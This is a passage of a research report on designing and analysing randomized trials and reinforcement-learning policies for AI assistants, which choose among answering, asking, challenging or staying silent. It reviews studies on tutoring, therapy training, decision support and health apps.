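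The same thing could happen with the student's assistant. Suppose researchers give 100 students a blunt assistant and 100 a gentle one. In each group, half the students are argumentative and score 70 on their reports, and half are agreeable and score 60, whatever the assistant does. Both groups average 65, so the trial correctly shows no difference between the assistants. But the blunt assistant challenges argumentative students six times on average and agreeable ones once. If the researchers compare students by the number of challenges they received, getting about six challenges instead of one will appear to add 10 points, although the challenges had no effect.

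Researchers who assign a kind of conversation often have to check whether it took place. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned some people personal topics and some non-personal topics, and let others choose freely. They then used a language model to classify what the conversations had been about. This is a sensible check on the assignment, but it doesn't make the conversations random, because participants still influenced what they discussed.

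Fresh and Shin distinguish several causal quantities that researchers tend to run together. Applied to the student's assistant, the main ones are these.

| Quantity | Question | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment effect | What does giving a student the blunt version do? | Randomizing students between versions |
| Opening-message effect | Does it matter how the assistant begins? | Randomizing the first message |
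| Policy effect | What if the assistant followed one rule instead of another all term? | Randomizing students between rules that stay the same |
| Message effect | What if it had challenged at this point instead of answering? | Randomizing the message at this point |
| Conversation effect | What if the student had had a different conversation altogether? | Chance, not the student, determining the whole conversation |
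| Feature effect | What does bluntness do? | Varying bluntness and nothing else that matters |
| Exposure effect | What do ten blunt messages do, compared with two? | Varying the amount of bluntness and nothing else that matters |

Most experiments with chatbots estimate one of the first three. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), for example, describes a pilot in which 21 people used an empathetic, a standard or a non-empathetic version of a coaching chatbot. This design compares whole styles of coaching, not individual replies. Estimating a policy effect also requires each policy to stay the same throughout the trial and not to depend on other participants. A company breaks these conditions if it updates its model halfway through, or if its chatbot learns from one participant which arguments to use on the next.

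Researchers can sometimes estimate a feature's effect from the effect of assignment by treating the assignment as an *instrument*, a random push towards the feature. If the blunt assistant makes three more challenges per student than the gentle one and raises scores by 1.5 points, each challenge appears to raise scores by 0.5 points. This holds only if bluntness affects scores solely through the number of challenges, but a blunt assistant may also write shorter explanations. The push must also work in the same direction for everyone, but some students might leave the conversation because of the bluntness and so receive fewer challenges.

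### Why transcripts are not enough

Fresh and Shin set out three conditions for estimating message effects from logs of ordinary conversations. All three are hard to meet, even though the logs contain plenty of challenges and answers.

The history of the conversation has to account for everything that influences both the next message and the outcome. Fresh and Shin doubt that it can, because a transcript may not reveal how engaged a person is or how their beliefs are changing. They may be too pessimistic about chatbots. If a chatbot has access only to the transcript, a user's hidden traits can influence its next message only through the transcript, so researchers who have all of it can in principle remove the confounding. In practice, almost no two transcripts are alike, so researchers have to group conversations by a summary, such as topic or tone, which may leave out whatever prompted the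 message.

A message must also mean the same thing in different conversations. In one of Fresh and Shin's examples, a chatbot tells two people that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. This comes across as sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after a series of dismissive replies.

Finally, as in a micro-randomized trial, each message must have some chance of following each history. This condition can fail, for example, if a chatbot is never rude after ten polite exchanges.

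### Randomizing at eligible turns

Fresh and Shin's remedy is to randomize closer to the message. At certain turns, which they call eligible, the researchers take the history as it stands and draw the next message at random, with probabilities they have chosen. Writing Q_t = 1 for an eligible turn, H_t for the history and Y for the outcome, the average effect of message a compared with message a′ is

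E[ Y(H_t, a) − Y(H_t, a′) | Q_t = 1 ].

This is close to the causal excursion effect, with eligibility in place of availability. It includes everything the message causes, such as an argument three turns later.

The design identifies an average effect only for eligible turns, and this average depends on the mix of conversations. Suppose a challenge raises the chance of a correction by 0.20 when the exchange has been friendly and lowers it by 0.10 when it has been tense. In a course where 80% of eligible turns are friendly, the average effect is +0.14. Where only 30% are friendly, it is −0.01, even though the effects within friendly and tense exchanges are unchanged.

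Fresh and Shin warn that even with this design, it is a strong assumption that conditioning on the history removes all confounding. That seems too cautious for the average effect, because the researchers set the probability of each move and can weight by it, as in any micro-randomized trial, without finding matching histories. They can estimate separate averages for friendly and tense exchanges in the same way, as long as they classify each exchange before randomizing the assistant's move.

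Randomizing whole messages still doesn't separate the features bundled in each one. A challenge may also be shorter and colder than an answer, so if challenges do badly, the cause could be the disagreement or the tone. The framework also needs an addition to cover an assistant that can choose when to write, because Fresh and Shin define a turn as a message from each side and so don't account for an assistant that could have written something and didn't.

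### A trial with psychotherapy students

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the first classroom trials to randomize an AI system's behaviour repeatedly for the same people. The researchers randomized what came after each conversation rather than the messages within it, which avoids some of the difficulties above.

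For five weeks, 25 students in a graduate psychotherapy course practised by talking aloud with simulated patients played by a version of GPT-4o. They started sessions whenever they liked. After each session, the system randomly assigned one of four review activities with equal probability. Each activity either included AI feedback or didn't, and invited the student to reflect either on the whole session or on particular things they had said. The feedback model assessed skills such as empathy and questioning and suggested alternative responses. When an activity combined feedback with reflection on particular statements, the screen showed the student's words beside the suggested alternative. The student then had to describe the differences, consider how the patient might have reacted and write a new response.

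Students completed 171 sessions, with a median of seven per student. They rated sessions from 1 to 7 on whether they were valuable for their development as therapists and whether they gave useful insights. The main outcome, perceived learning, was the average of these two ratings. The table shows the average for the reference activity and the difference from it for each of the other three, with 95% confidence intervals.

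| Review activity | Main analysis | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no feedback (reference) | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Utterances, no feedback | −0.55 (−2.18 to 1.08) | −0.85 (−2.10 to 0.40) |
| Whole session, with feedback | +0.05 (−0.91 to 1.02) | −0.01 (−0.39 to 0.37) |
| Utterances, with feedback | +1.29 (0.29 to 2.29) | +1.00 (0.32 to 1.67) |

In the main analysis, feedback combined with utterance-level reflection raised perceived learning by 1.29 points, to 5.90. Neither component had a detectable effect without the other. Louie and colleagues write that the combination "significantly outperformed all conditions", but they report testing it only against the reference activity.

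A display fault affected that reference. In both whole-session activities, the reflection prompt failed to appear at 48% of decision points, and the main analysis excludes these points by marking them as unavailable. But a system must determine availability before it chooses an activity, and this fault arose only after it had chosen a whole-session one. Lin and Qian give a technical glitch as an example of unavailability unrelated to treatment, whereas this glitch was directly related to it. If the fault occurred at random within those activities, excluding the sessions only reduces precision. If it occurred mostly in sessions that students found useless, the remaining reference ratings are too high and the analysis understates the benefit of the combination, while a fault mostly in good sessions would lead it to overstate the benefit.

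The sensitivity analysis keeps these decision points and gives an effect of 1.00 point. This figure is safer because it compares the groups as they were randomized. It measures the effect of assigning an activity, whether or not the prompt appeared, so about half of the reference sessions in the comparison had no reflection prompt.

Neither analysis solves the problem of missing ratings. Students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions (53%), and an activity that takes effort could easily influence who stays to give a rating. If students rated a similar share of sessions for every activity, and the combination made no difference in the unrated sessions, the effect over all sessions would be about 0.53 points instead of 1.00. The overall effect would be zero only if unrated sessions with the combination averaged about 1.1 points below unrated reference sessions. That seems unlikely, so the combination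 probably did raise perceived learning, though perhaps by much less than 1.29 points.

Students completed only 16 of 88 reflection exercises at the utterance level (18.2%) and 1 of 48 at the session level (2.1%). Louie and colleagues describe this as a nine-fold difference, but the session-level rate reflects a single completed exercise. Because students completed so few exercises, the higher ratings may come more from reading an alternative beside their own words than from writing about it. With feedback, students who did the exercises revised 15 of 17 responses, combining the AI's suggestion with their own words in ten cases and adopting it unchanged in five. Without feedback, students revised 5 of 10.

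Because students may feel they have learned without having improved, the researchers used classifiers to measure four skills in each student's next session. After feedback with utterance-level reflection, the use of strong questions fell by 0.129 (interval −0.25 to −0.01), compared with a reference value of 0.362. Louie and colleagues suggest students were engaging critically with the feedback and trying other strategies. The students may instead have become worse at asking questions, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

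The fall in strong questions could also be a chance result. Four skills and three comparisons make 12 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive. The published figures for empathy and for reflections (restating what the patient has said) are also identical in every row, which suggests a copying error. The fall is therefore weak evidence of harm, but the trial gives no evidence that the preferred activity improved any of the four skills.

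### An illustrative trial of all four intervention types

The design below shows how researchers could randomize the moves of the student's assistant within a conversation. Nobody has run this trial, and all its numbers are invented.

**Eligible turns.** A turn can be eligible only if the student is available, has just finished a section and has no request waiting. The section must also contain a claim that the data don't support, so that there is something to challenge. The assistant then drafts an answer, a question and a challenge about that claim, and a second model checks each draft for accuracy and type. The turn is eligible only if all three drafts pass. The assistant has to write all three before the draw because a good challenge may be harder to write than a good answer. If it wrote only the type drawn, and the researchers discarded the turns where it failed, they could discard more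 challenges than answers, which would repeat the problem with the display fault.

The assistant stays silent with probability 0.4 and answers, asks or challenges with probability 0.2 each. It records the state of the draft, all three messages, the probabilities and the result. For the next ten minutes, it replies normally if the student writes to it but sends no unprompted messages. Eligible turns are at least ten minutes apart, so outcome periods don't overlap. The researchers keep the same version of the model all term.

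**Wording.** The three messages should differ in type but as little as possible in content. For the sentence "Sleeping more raises exam marks", they might be:

| Type | Message |
|---|---|
| Answer | Paid work could affect both sleep and marks, so the survey shows only an association. You could write, "Students who slept longer tended to have higher marks." |
| Ask | Paid work could affect both sleep and marks. Did your survey record who has a job? |
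| Challenge | Paid work could affect both sleep and marks, so your survey doesn't support the word "raises". |
| Stay silent | (none) |

All three messages mention paid work, so a difference between them can't be due to one of them leaving it out. This makes the comparison somewhat less realistic, because an assistant that only wanted information would probably ask its question without the explanation.

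A tutoring system can also keep the content the same over a whole exchange. *The More the Merrier?* (Chi, VanLehn and Litman, 2010) did this with Cordillera, a physics tutor that could either ask the student for the next step or supply it. When the problem was to find a rock's speed, for example, Cordillera could ask which principle applied or say that the definition of kinetic energy applied, and the dialogue continued from the same line either way. It made about 260 such choices per student. The study compared two sets of rules for making these choices, one meant to promote learning and one meant to be less useful. Among the 57 students who finished, those taught under the first set scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on the final test, after working on the same problems for about the same time. This shows that the choice between asking and telling can matter when the content is the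 same, but the study compared whole sets of rules, so it doesn't show what any single question did.

Tone is harder to equalize, since even a polite challenge is a disagreement. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) suggests studying changes of style, such as making a text more formal, because writers can apply them to almost any text, while exact wordings rarely recur. The trial could likewise randomly make each message blunt or gentle, whatever its type. If blunt challenges did badly and gentle ones did well, the researchers would know that disagreement itself was not the problem.

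**Outcomes.** Ten minutes after each eligible turn, a grader compares the two versions of the draft without knowing which type the assistant used. The main outcome is whether the student has corrected the claim in their own words. This puts answers at a disadvantage because students can paste them, so the grader also records whether the claim is now correct in any wording. Suppose that after an answer 70% of claims are correct but only 20% are corrected in the student's own words, while after a challenge the figures are 45% and 40%. Answering would then be better for the report, though challenging might be better for the student. The reply rate would be a poor outcome because students are more likely to reply to a question than to silence. At the end of term, each student writes up a new data set without the assistant. Every student has received a mixture of all four types, so this test can't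 rank the types as clearly as the ten-minute outcomes can.

**Size.** To detect a difference of 10 percentage points between answering and challenging, with 80% power and an outcome that succeeds about half the time, the trial needs about 1,960 eligible turns. If each student has three eligible turns in each of ten sessions, that means 66 students. Lin and Qian advise adding 10 to 20% when the probabilities are unequal and the treatment may affect how much the outcome varies, which brings the total to between 73 and 79 students. In their own example, 93 people with 210 decision points each are enough to detect a difference of only 0.053 standard deviations, but few conversations have 210 moments when all four types of move make sense.

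### Turns that should never be randomized

Randomizing is defensible when nobody knows which type is best and none of them could do serious harm. At some turns one of these conditions fails, and the assistant should follow a fixed rule:

- If the student writes about self-harm or seems to be in danger, the assistant always responds with appropriate help.
- If the student is about to do something they can't undo, such as submitting a file that contains classmates' names, it always warns them.
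- If the assistant needs permission to act, for example to delete part of the draft, it always asks.
- If it discovers that its own earlier advice was wrong, it always tells the student.
- If the student has turned off unrequested messages or is taking an exam, it always stays silent.

Direct requests are a less extreme case. Ignoring a student who has asked for help would be rude and would soon drive people away, so the assistant should never stay silent there. It can still randomize among answering, asking and challenging if each would be a reasonable reply. The researchers should analyse these turns separately, with answering as the reference, because there are no silent turns to compare with.

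Researchers shouldn't extend the trial's results to the turns in the list. For example, a finding that silence is usually best after a finished section wouldn't justify delaying a warning about the classmates' names.

The safety check will also miss cases. Suppose one eligible turn in 10,000 involves a student in serious distress and the check catches 95% of them. In a trial with 2,000 turns, a miss is very unlikely. In a product with 10 million turns, the check would miss 50, and the assistant would stay silent at about 20 of those. A company that randomizes on this scale therefore needs a second check that runs after the draw and can override it. If the override sends a warning, the researchers should keep that turn in the group the draw assigned it to rather than mark it as unavailable afterwards.

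The silent turns raise a milder concern, because the assistant knowingly leaves an error in a student's coursework. It could list any remaining errors at the end of each session, so that silence only delays the correction. Students should also know about the randomization in advance. Louie and colleagues visited the class, handed out an information sheet and explained that it was normal for some students to receive AI feedback when others did not. For the student's assistant, the explanation would have to cover silence, since students might otherwise assume that a section without a message was correct.

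## Learning which intervention type to choose

A designer can use a micro-randomized trial to estimate the effect of each intervention type in each situation. Turning those estimates into a policy can be easy. For example, if messages help only when the student is stuck, the assistant should send them only then. It gets harder when there is little data for each situation, and harder still when one choice changes what will help later.

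### Bandits and the immediate outcome

A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm that learns to choose among options when only the immediate reward counts. At each decision point, it observes the context, estimates the reward of each intervention type, chooses one and updates its estimate based on the reward it receives.

The assistant can't just choose the type with the best average so far, because a few early failures could permanently rule out a good type, as with the evening messages. The *ε-greedy* rule avoids this by picking a type at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picking the one with the best average. *Thompson sampling* instead picks each type with the probability that it is the best one, given the data. If asking seems to beat answering by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, there is about an 84% chance that asking is better, so the assistant asks about 84% of the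 time. Both methods keep randomizing with known probabilities, so researchers can still estimate effects from the data. The standard errors need more care, though, because earlier outcomes influence later probabilities.

A bandit doesn't account for how its choice affects later decision points. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) simulates messages that encourage walking. Each message raises a person's habituation, a number from 0 to 1, by 0.05, and each day without a message lowers it by a tenth of its value. A well-chosen message adds 200 × (1 − habituation) steps. Sending a message never reduces that day's steps, so a bandit tends to send too often. Under these settings, someone who starts with no habituation and gets a well-chosen message every day for 50 days walks 1,900 extra steps in total, because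 the messages stop working after 20 days. With a message every other day instead, the total is about 3,300.

Karine and Marlin's system also lets a language model veto the bandit's messages. The simulated person describes how they feel, such as having a twisted ankle, and the language model cancels a message that doesn't fit. This helped most when people were often unable to walk. But these people also took more steps than people who were rarely unable to walk, because the cancelled messages gave habituation time to fall. The same effect may explain why the most accurate of the three language models did not produce the most steps, since the other two cancelled some messages needlessly. If needless cancellations improve a policy, its reward doesn't account for all the harm a message does.

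### Q-learning and later outcomes

Full reinforcement learning counts later rewards too. *Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total reward that will follow if the assistant takes action a now and the best available actions afterwards. After each decision, the algorithm takes the reward r and the next state s′ and updates the entry:

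Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket holds the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, the algorithm values only the immediate reward, like a bandit.

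Suppose the student keeps getting stuck on the difference between correlation and cause. An answer leads to progress 70% of the time but teaches nothing. A question leads to progress only 40% of the time, but each question has a 50% chance of helping the student understand the idea, after which the student makes progress 90% of the time without help. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always answering is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.5) = 1.4 and asking until the student understands is worth about 1.1, so the assistant should answer. With γ = 0.9, answering is worth 7 and asking about 8.1, so it should ask.

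The update shows how the algorithm could learn this. Suppose the table assigns a value of 5 to asking and 9 to the state in which the student understands the idea. The assistant asks, and the student makes no progress within ten minutes but does come to understand the idea. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value of asking rises to 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 9 − 5) = 5.31, despite the immediate failure. A bandit would have lowered its estimate. But Q-learning can raise the value this way only if the state records whether the student understands, which the assistant has to infer.

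Q-learning can use data gathered under a different policy, so a designer can apply it to data from a finished trial. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning, while an *online* algorithm keeps learning as it makes decisions. In both cases, counting later rewards takes more data, because each entry in the table is estimated partly from other entries, and errors in those entries affect it. Karine and Marlin point out that health trials often have fewer than ten decision points a day and at most a few hundred participants. With so little data, they note, bandits tend to do better than full reinforcement learning, even though the bandits' assumptions are wrong.

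### Four kinds of help with a decision

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct early test of whether an assistant can learn which kind of help to give. Participants had to decide which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is 31, obese and inactive, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. On each question, a simulated AI could give no help, an explanation only (such as that pilates supports flexibility), a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation that appeared only if the participant clicked a button. In this report's terms, the recommendation is an answer and no help is silence. The AI could not ask participants questions or challenge their reasoning.

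To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people 33 questions each. Nine were unassisted test questions, split between the beginning, middle and end. The other 24 came in two blocks of 12, with four questions on each of three concepts, such as safety or the person's goal. For each block, the researchers randomly assigned each concept either one kind of help or no help, choosing no help less often than each kind of help. One participant might get explanations on all four safety questions in a block and no help on the questions about goals.

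The reward for each assisted question was

r = (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × learning.

Accuracy is 1 if the participant answered the question correctly and 0 if not. Learning is 1 if they later correctly answered the unassisted test question on the same concept. The parameter λ sets how much the later test counts relative to the current answer, and γ sets how much the rewards from later questions count. The accuracy policy used λ = 0 and γ = 0, which makes it a bandit. The learning policy used λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. A combined policy, which the researchers added for their second experiment, used λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.

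The policies chose among the four kinds of help in each of 64 states. Each state combined one of four concepts with four yes-or-no variables: whether the AI's recommendation was correct, whether the participant had done well on the concept so far, whether they had done well on the first test, and whether they were high in *need for cognition*, the personality trait of liking effortful thinking.

The accuracy policies mostly gave a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they gave no help to people high in need for cognition, and either no help or help on demand to people low in it. For the second group, these two options were often the same in practice, because they had clicked for help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the first group. The learning policies chose explanations alone, or help on demand, more often for people low in need for cognition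 than for those high in it.

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new participants. The first experiment compared the accuracy policy, the learning policy, and always giving both a recommendation and an explanation. The second added the combined policy, always giving an explanation alone, and choosing the intervention type at random. The table shows which differences were statistically significant for people with low and high need for cognition.

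| Comparison | 316 people: low | 316 people: high | 964 people: low | 964 people: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help: accuracy policy against always recommending | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Accuracy with help: accuracy policy against learning policy | No significant difference | Better | Better | Better |
| Learning: learning policy against always recommending | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
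| Learning: learning policy against accuracy policy | Better | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The gains in accuracy were large enough to matter. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the accuracy policy, compared with 59% for people working alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

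The learning policy did significantly better in only one comparison, against the accuracy policy among people low in need for cognition in the first, smaller experiment (p = 0.02). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment didn't repeat this result because it gave people too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21. The first experiment's result could also have been chance, given how many comparisons they made. They count the comparison with always recommending as support for their hypothesis, because they had predicted that the learning policy would be at least as good. But in the first experiment, the confidence interval for people low in need for cognition runs from −0.34 to 0.48 standard deviations, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or noticeable harm.

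A much simpler policy, always giving an explanation without a recommendation, may have done more for learning. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more under this policy than when they always got both (p = 0.04). They also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. The evidence on learning is weak here too, because a test of all six policies together found no significant difference. People high in need for cognition felt that they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than when they always got a recommendation, but their test scores did not differ significantly.

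### An AI that knew when it was wrong

The accuracy result has a serious limitation. The state included a variable for whether the AI's recommendation was correct, which the researchers took from the expert's answers. Each question had only two options, so a system with this variable could have been right every time by switching to the other option whenever the recommendation was wrong. Beating an AI that is right 71% of the time is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the variable is unrealistic and say they used it to keep the experiment simple.

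A real assistant would have to rely on an estimate of its own confidence. Suppose people follow every recommendation they see and are right 59% of the time without one. If the assistant withholds exactly the 29% of recommendations that are wrong, people are right 88% of the time. If it withholds only 70% of the wrong ones and also withholds 20% of the right ones, they are right 77% of the time. That is still better than the 71% they would get by following the AI every time, but the gain falls from 17 percentage points to 6.

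The random assignment of help also produced little data. The researchers based their sample size on a calculator for micro-randomized trials, with 24 decision points per person. But they assigned help by concept and block instead of by question, so each person had only six random assignments, for a total of 852 across the study. Each assignment was followed by one test question on the concept. Whether the AI was right made no visible difference to the learning policies, which leaves 32 states and four kinds of help, or about seven test answers per combination if spread evenly. A success rate based on seven answers has a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Even if all four kinds of help had a true success rate of 50%, the one with the highest observed rate would average about 70%. A policy that picks the kind of help with the highest observed rate in each state would then be choosing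 mostly on noise, which may be why the learning policies had so little effect.

Assigning help in blocks made sense because a test answer would otherwise have reflected several kinds of help and could not have been credited to any one of them. But it also means that the data contain no examples of the switching from question to question that the accuracy policy does. In the data, someone who got no help on a safety question had got none on the other safety questions in that block. Under the accuracy policy, the same person might get three recommendations and then nothing. By then they might have come to rely on the AI, or they might take its silence as a sign of doubt. Buçinca and colleagues tested the finished policies on people, so the gains in accuracy are real, but there may be better policies that could not be learned from these data.

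### Learning while the trial runs

In health research, several teams have used online algorithms, which learn while people are using them. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) contrasts this approach with trials of fixed rules, which mainly benefit future patients. An online algorithm is meant to help the people already enrolled by using their past responses to choose what they get next.

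HeartSteps made this change in its second version. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used data from the first trial to simulate participants and compare algorithms before choosing one. The chosen algorithm decided when to suggest a walk, again with steps over the next 30 minutes as the proximal outcome. For the third version, the team is replacing step counts with people's feelings about physical activity. Newer evidence, which step counts alone could not have provided, suggests that these feelings affect whether people stay active more than short bouts of walking do.

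Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth well, uses such an algorithm. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 79 dental patients in Los Angeles who each took part for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time. It based each decision on the time of day, how well the person had brushed and how many prompts they had received over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before.

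The algorithm was a version of Thompson sampling. It modelled the advantage of sending a prompt as a weighted sum of these variables, and every Sunday it updated the weights with everyone's data. In standard Thompson sampling, the chance of sending a prompt equals the probability that the advantage is above zero. Oralytics used a smoother function so that small changes in the data would not cause abrupt changes in the policy.

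Trella and colleagues dealt with delayed burden by changing the reward. They combined a score for brushing quality, measured by a sensor in the toothbrush, with an approximation of how a prompt would affect the person later. Suppose a message from the student's assistant raises the chance of progress by 0.05, but the designer estimates that it reduces later progress by 0.08 if the student has already had many messages that week. With a similar adjustment to the reward, the advantage of sending the message is −0.03, so the bandit tends to stay silent. This requires far less data than learning the later effects from scratch, but if the designer's estimate is wrong, the policy will be wrong too. Recording recent prompts as a tailoring variable is useful but isn't enough on its own, because it shows how much burden the person has already had, not how much the next prompt will add.

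Each person had only 140 decision points, so Oralytics learned one policy for everybody. In simulations based on the trial data, the shared policy gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 for a separate policy per person. This difference is negligible, although Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile. It suggests that a designer with this much data per person has little to gain or lose by learning separate policies.

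Learning online also makes a trial easier to spoil. In the Oralytics trial, the service that chose prompts went down several times, affecting more than 20 people on some days, and each phone fell back on the last schedule it had received. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse problem in HeartSteps. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates, which the system later overwrote with the real counts. Researchers then couldn't reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions. An assistant that learns online has to store the data it used for each decision, including estimates that turned out to be wrong.

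### Telling personalization from chance

After a few weeks, an online algorithm will usually treat different situations differently. This doesn't show that it has learned what works in each, because an algorithm that starts with little data can develop such a pattern by chance. Trella and colleagues tested for chance patterns by resampling, a method from earlier work on HeartSteps and similar apps.

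They divided the algorithm's estimate of the advantage of sending a prompt in a given situation by the estimate's uncertainty, and tracked this ratio over the trial. They then ran the algorithm 500 times in a simulated version of the trial where prompts had no advantage in that situation. If the ratio from the real trial moved well outside the range of the simulated ones, it was unlikely to be due to luck.

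They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three:

| Time | Recent brushing | Prompts in past week | Opened app the day before | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | Poor (28 seconds) | At 20% of decision points | No | Prompts help | Probably real |
| Morning | Nearly ideal (100 seconds) | At 45% | Yes | Prompts don't help | Probably real |
| Morning | Poor (28 seconds) | At 45% | No | Prompts help | Probably chance |

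For the last row, simulations without any advantage produced curves very similar to the algorithm's estimate, which had risen steadily over the trial. The rise may therefore not reflect a real advantage, even though someone who brushes badly and ignores the app might well need a prompt.

The test depends on how well the simulated participants resemble real ones, and with 16 situations, one or two could stand out by chance. It also checks only whether the algorithm learned where prompts work better, which an algorithm can do without improving anyone's brushing very much. Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main health results to a separate analysis.

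In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned choices help people more than random ones. They randomly assigned 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. One group got no additional messages. The other three got one message a day from the same collection. The message's theme (such as planning or social opportunity) and time (morning or afternoon) were chosen at random in one of these groups, by a fixed rule based on a questionnaire about the person's barriers to exercise in another, and by a bandit in the third. The bandit's reward was the change in steps over the 24 hours after a message, relative to the person's usual level.

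| The bandit group's extra steps per day | After one month | After two months (main outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Against no messages | +296 | +210 |
| Against random messages | +218 | No significant difference |
| Against the fixed rule | +238 | No significant difference |

Comparing the bandit with random messages isolates the value of its choices. Learning helped at one month, but not on the outcome that Lee and colleagues had chosen in advance. The benefit may have faded, or the trial may have been too imprecise to detect it. The main analysis also covers only 7,711 of the people enrolled. The fixed rule did no better than random choice, which is a reason for caution about writing a policy by hand from a questionnaire.

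It is unclear how much the bandit's own choices contributed to the gain. Lee and colleagues define ε as the probability of choosing at random and set it at 0.7 or 0.8, which would make most of the bandit group's messages random. But they also write that a lower ε means more exploration, which is true only if ε is the probability of following the model. If the first definition is right, a gain of 218 steps over random messages is surprisingly large. All three groups got a message every day, so the bandit could not learn when to stay silent.

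### Choosing the type before the content

Lee and colleagues' bandit chose a theme and a time, and the system then picked one of roughly 25 messages on that theme at random. A bandit needs much less data when it doesn't have to learn which message to send. Suppose the student's assistant has 1,000 decision points and can stay silent or pick from ten versions each of an answer, a question and a challenge. Split evenly, that gives each of the 31 options about 32 trials. If the assistant learns only which of the four types to use, each type gets 250 trials.

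Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, use the same division for an assistant that helps forgetful users. A simulated user sees an object at the start of a maze and has to walk to the matching object at the other end, but may forget the object on the way. At each step, the assistant can do nothing, remind the user of something they saw earlier, or tell them which way to go. The assistant is penalized slightly for reminders and more for directions. Reinforcement learning chooses the type of help, and hand-written rules then supply the content, such as the best next move.

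The assistant infers how forgetful a user is from their behaviour. A user who turns back to look at the object has probably forgotten it. The assistant keeps many guesses about the user's rate of forgetting and what they currently remember, and gives more weight to guesses that would have predicted the user's last move. In a separate test, the average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps.

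The policy it learned rarely intervened for users with good memories, gave more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful users, and relied more on directions for those who would forget a reminder at once. It tended to help just before the user had to choose which way to go. For the student, a reminder might be "You noted earlier that some classmates have jobs", while a direction would be the corrected sentence. A student who understood the point an hour ago may need only the reminder.

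Zhu and colleagues simulated all of these users and decided how they would react. The users always believed a reminder, but followed a direction only when they were uncertain. The assistant knew the correct route. But a student using a writing assistant may reject a true reminder, and the assistant's corrected sentence may be wrong.

Choosing the type before drafting the content can lower the success rate when the quality of the content varies. Suppose answers succeed 60% of the time, while half of the assistant's challenges are well judged and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed only 20% of the time. Challenges average 50%, so a policy that considers only types will always answer. If the assistant first drafted each type and could recognize a good challenge, it could challenge when it had one and answer otherwise, which would succeed 70% of the time. Language models can write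 these drafts easily, so the quality of each draft could serve as a tailoring variable. The learned values would also go out of date whenever a company updated the model that writes the drafts, because the new model's challenges might work better or worse.

### Users who are still learning

Many systems infer what people want from their choices, assuming that people know what is good for them and only occasionally make mistakes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when the person is still learning what is good for them. In each round, the person requests one of several options. The assistant sees the request and picks an option, which may differ from the one requested. Only the person then sees how good the result was.

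If the person already knows which option is best and requests it more often than any other, the assistant can pick the most requested option and make only a limited number of mistakes. If the person is still learning, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose the student would benefit most from challenges, but the first one comes at a bad moment. The student concludes that challenges are useless and requests answers from then on. The assistant counts the requests and always answers, so neither of them gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that, for some sets of options, an assistant that follows this strategy and a person who always requests whichever option has worked best so far have a positive chance of getting stuck on the worse option forever.

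They also trained assistants for simulated people who chose among four options in each of 50 rounds. Each choice gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the assistant changed the total reward, compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant trained for this way of learning | Assistant trained for someone who already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
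| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that ignored the fact that the person was learning did worse than no assistant in four cases out of five. The nearly optimal learner did slightly worse even with the right assistant than with none. That loss comes from imperfect training, since an ideal assistant could have left that person's choices alone.

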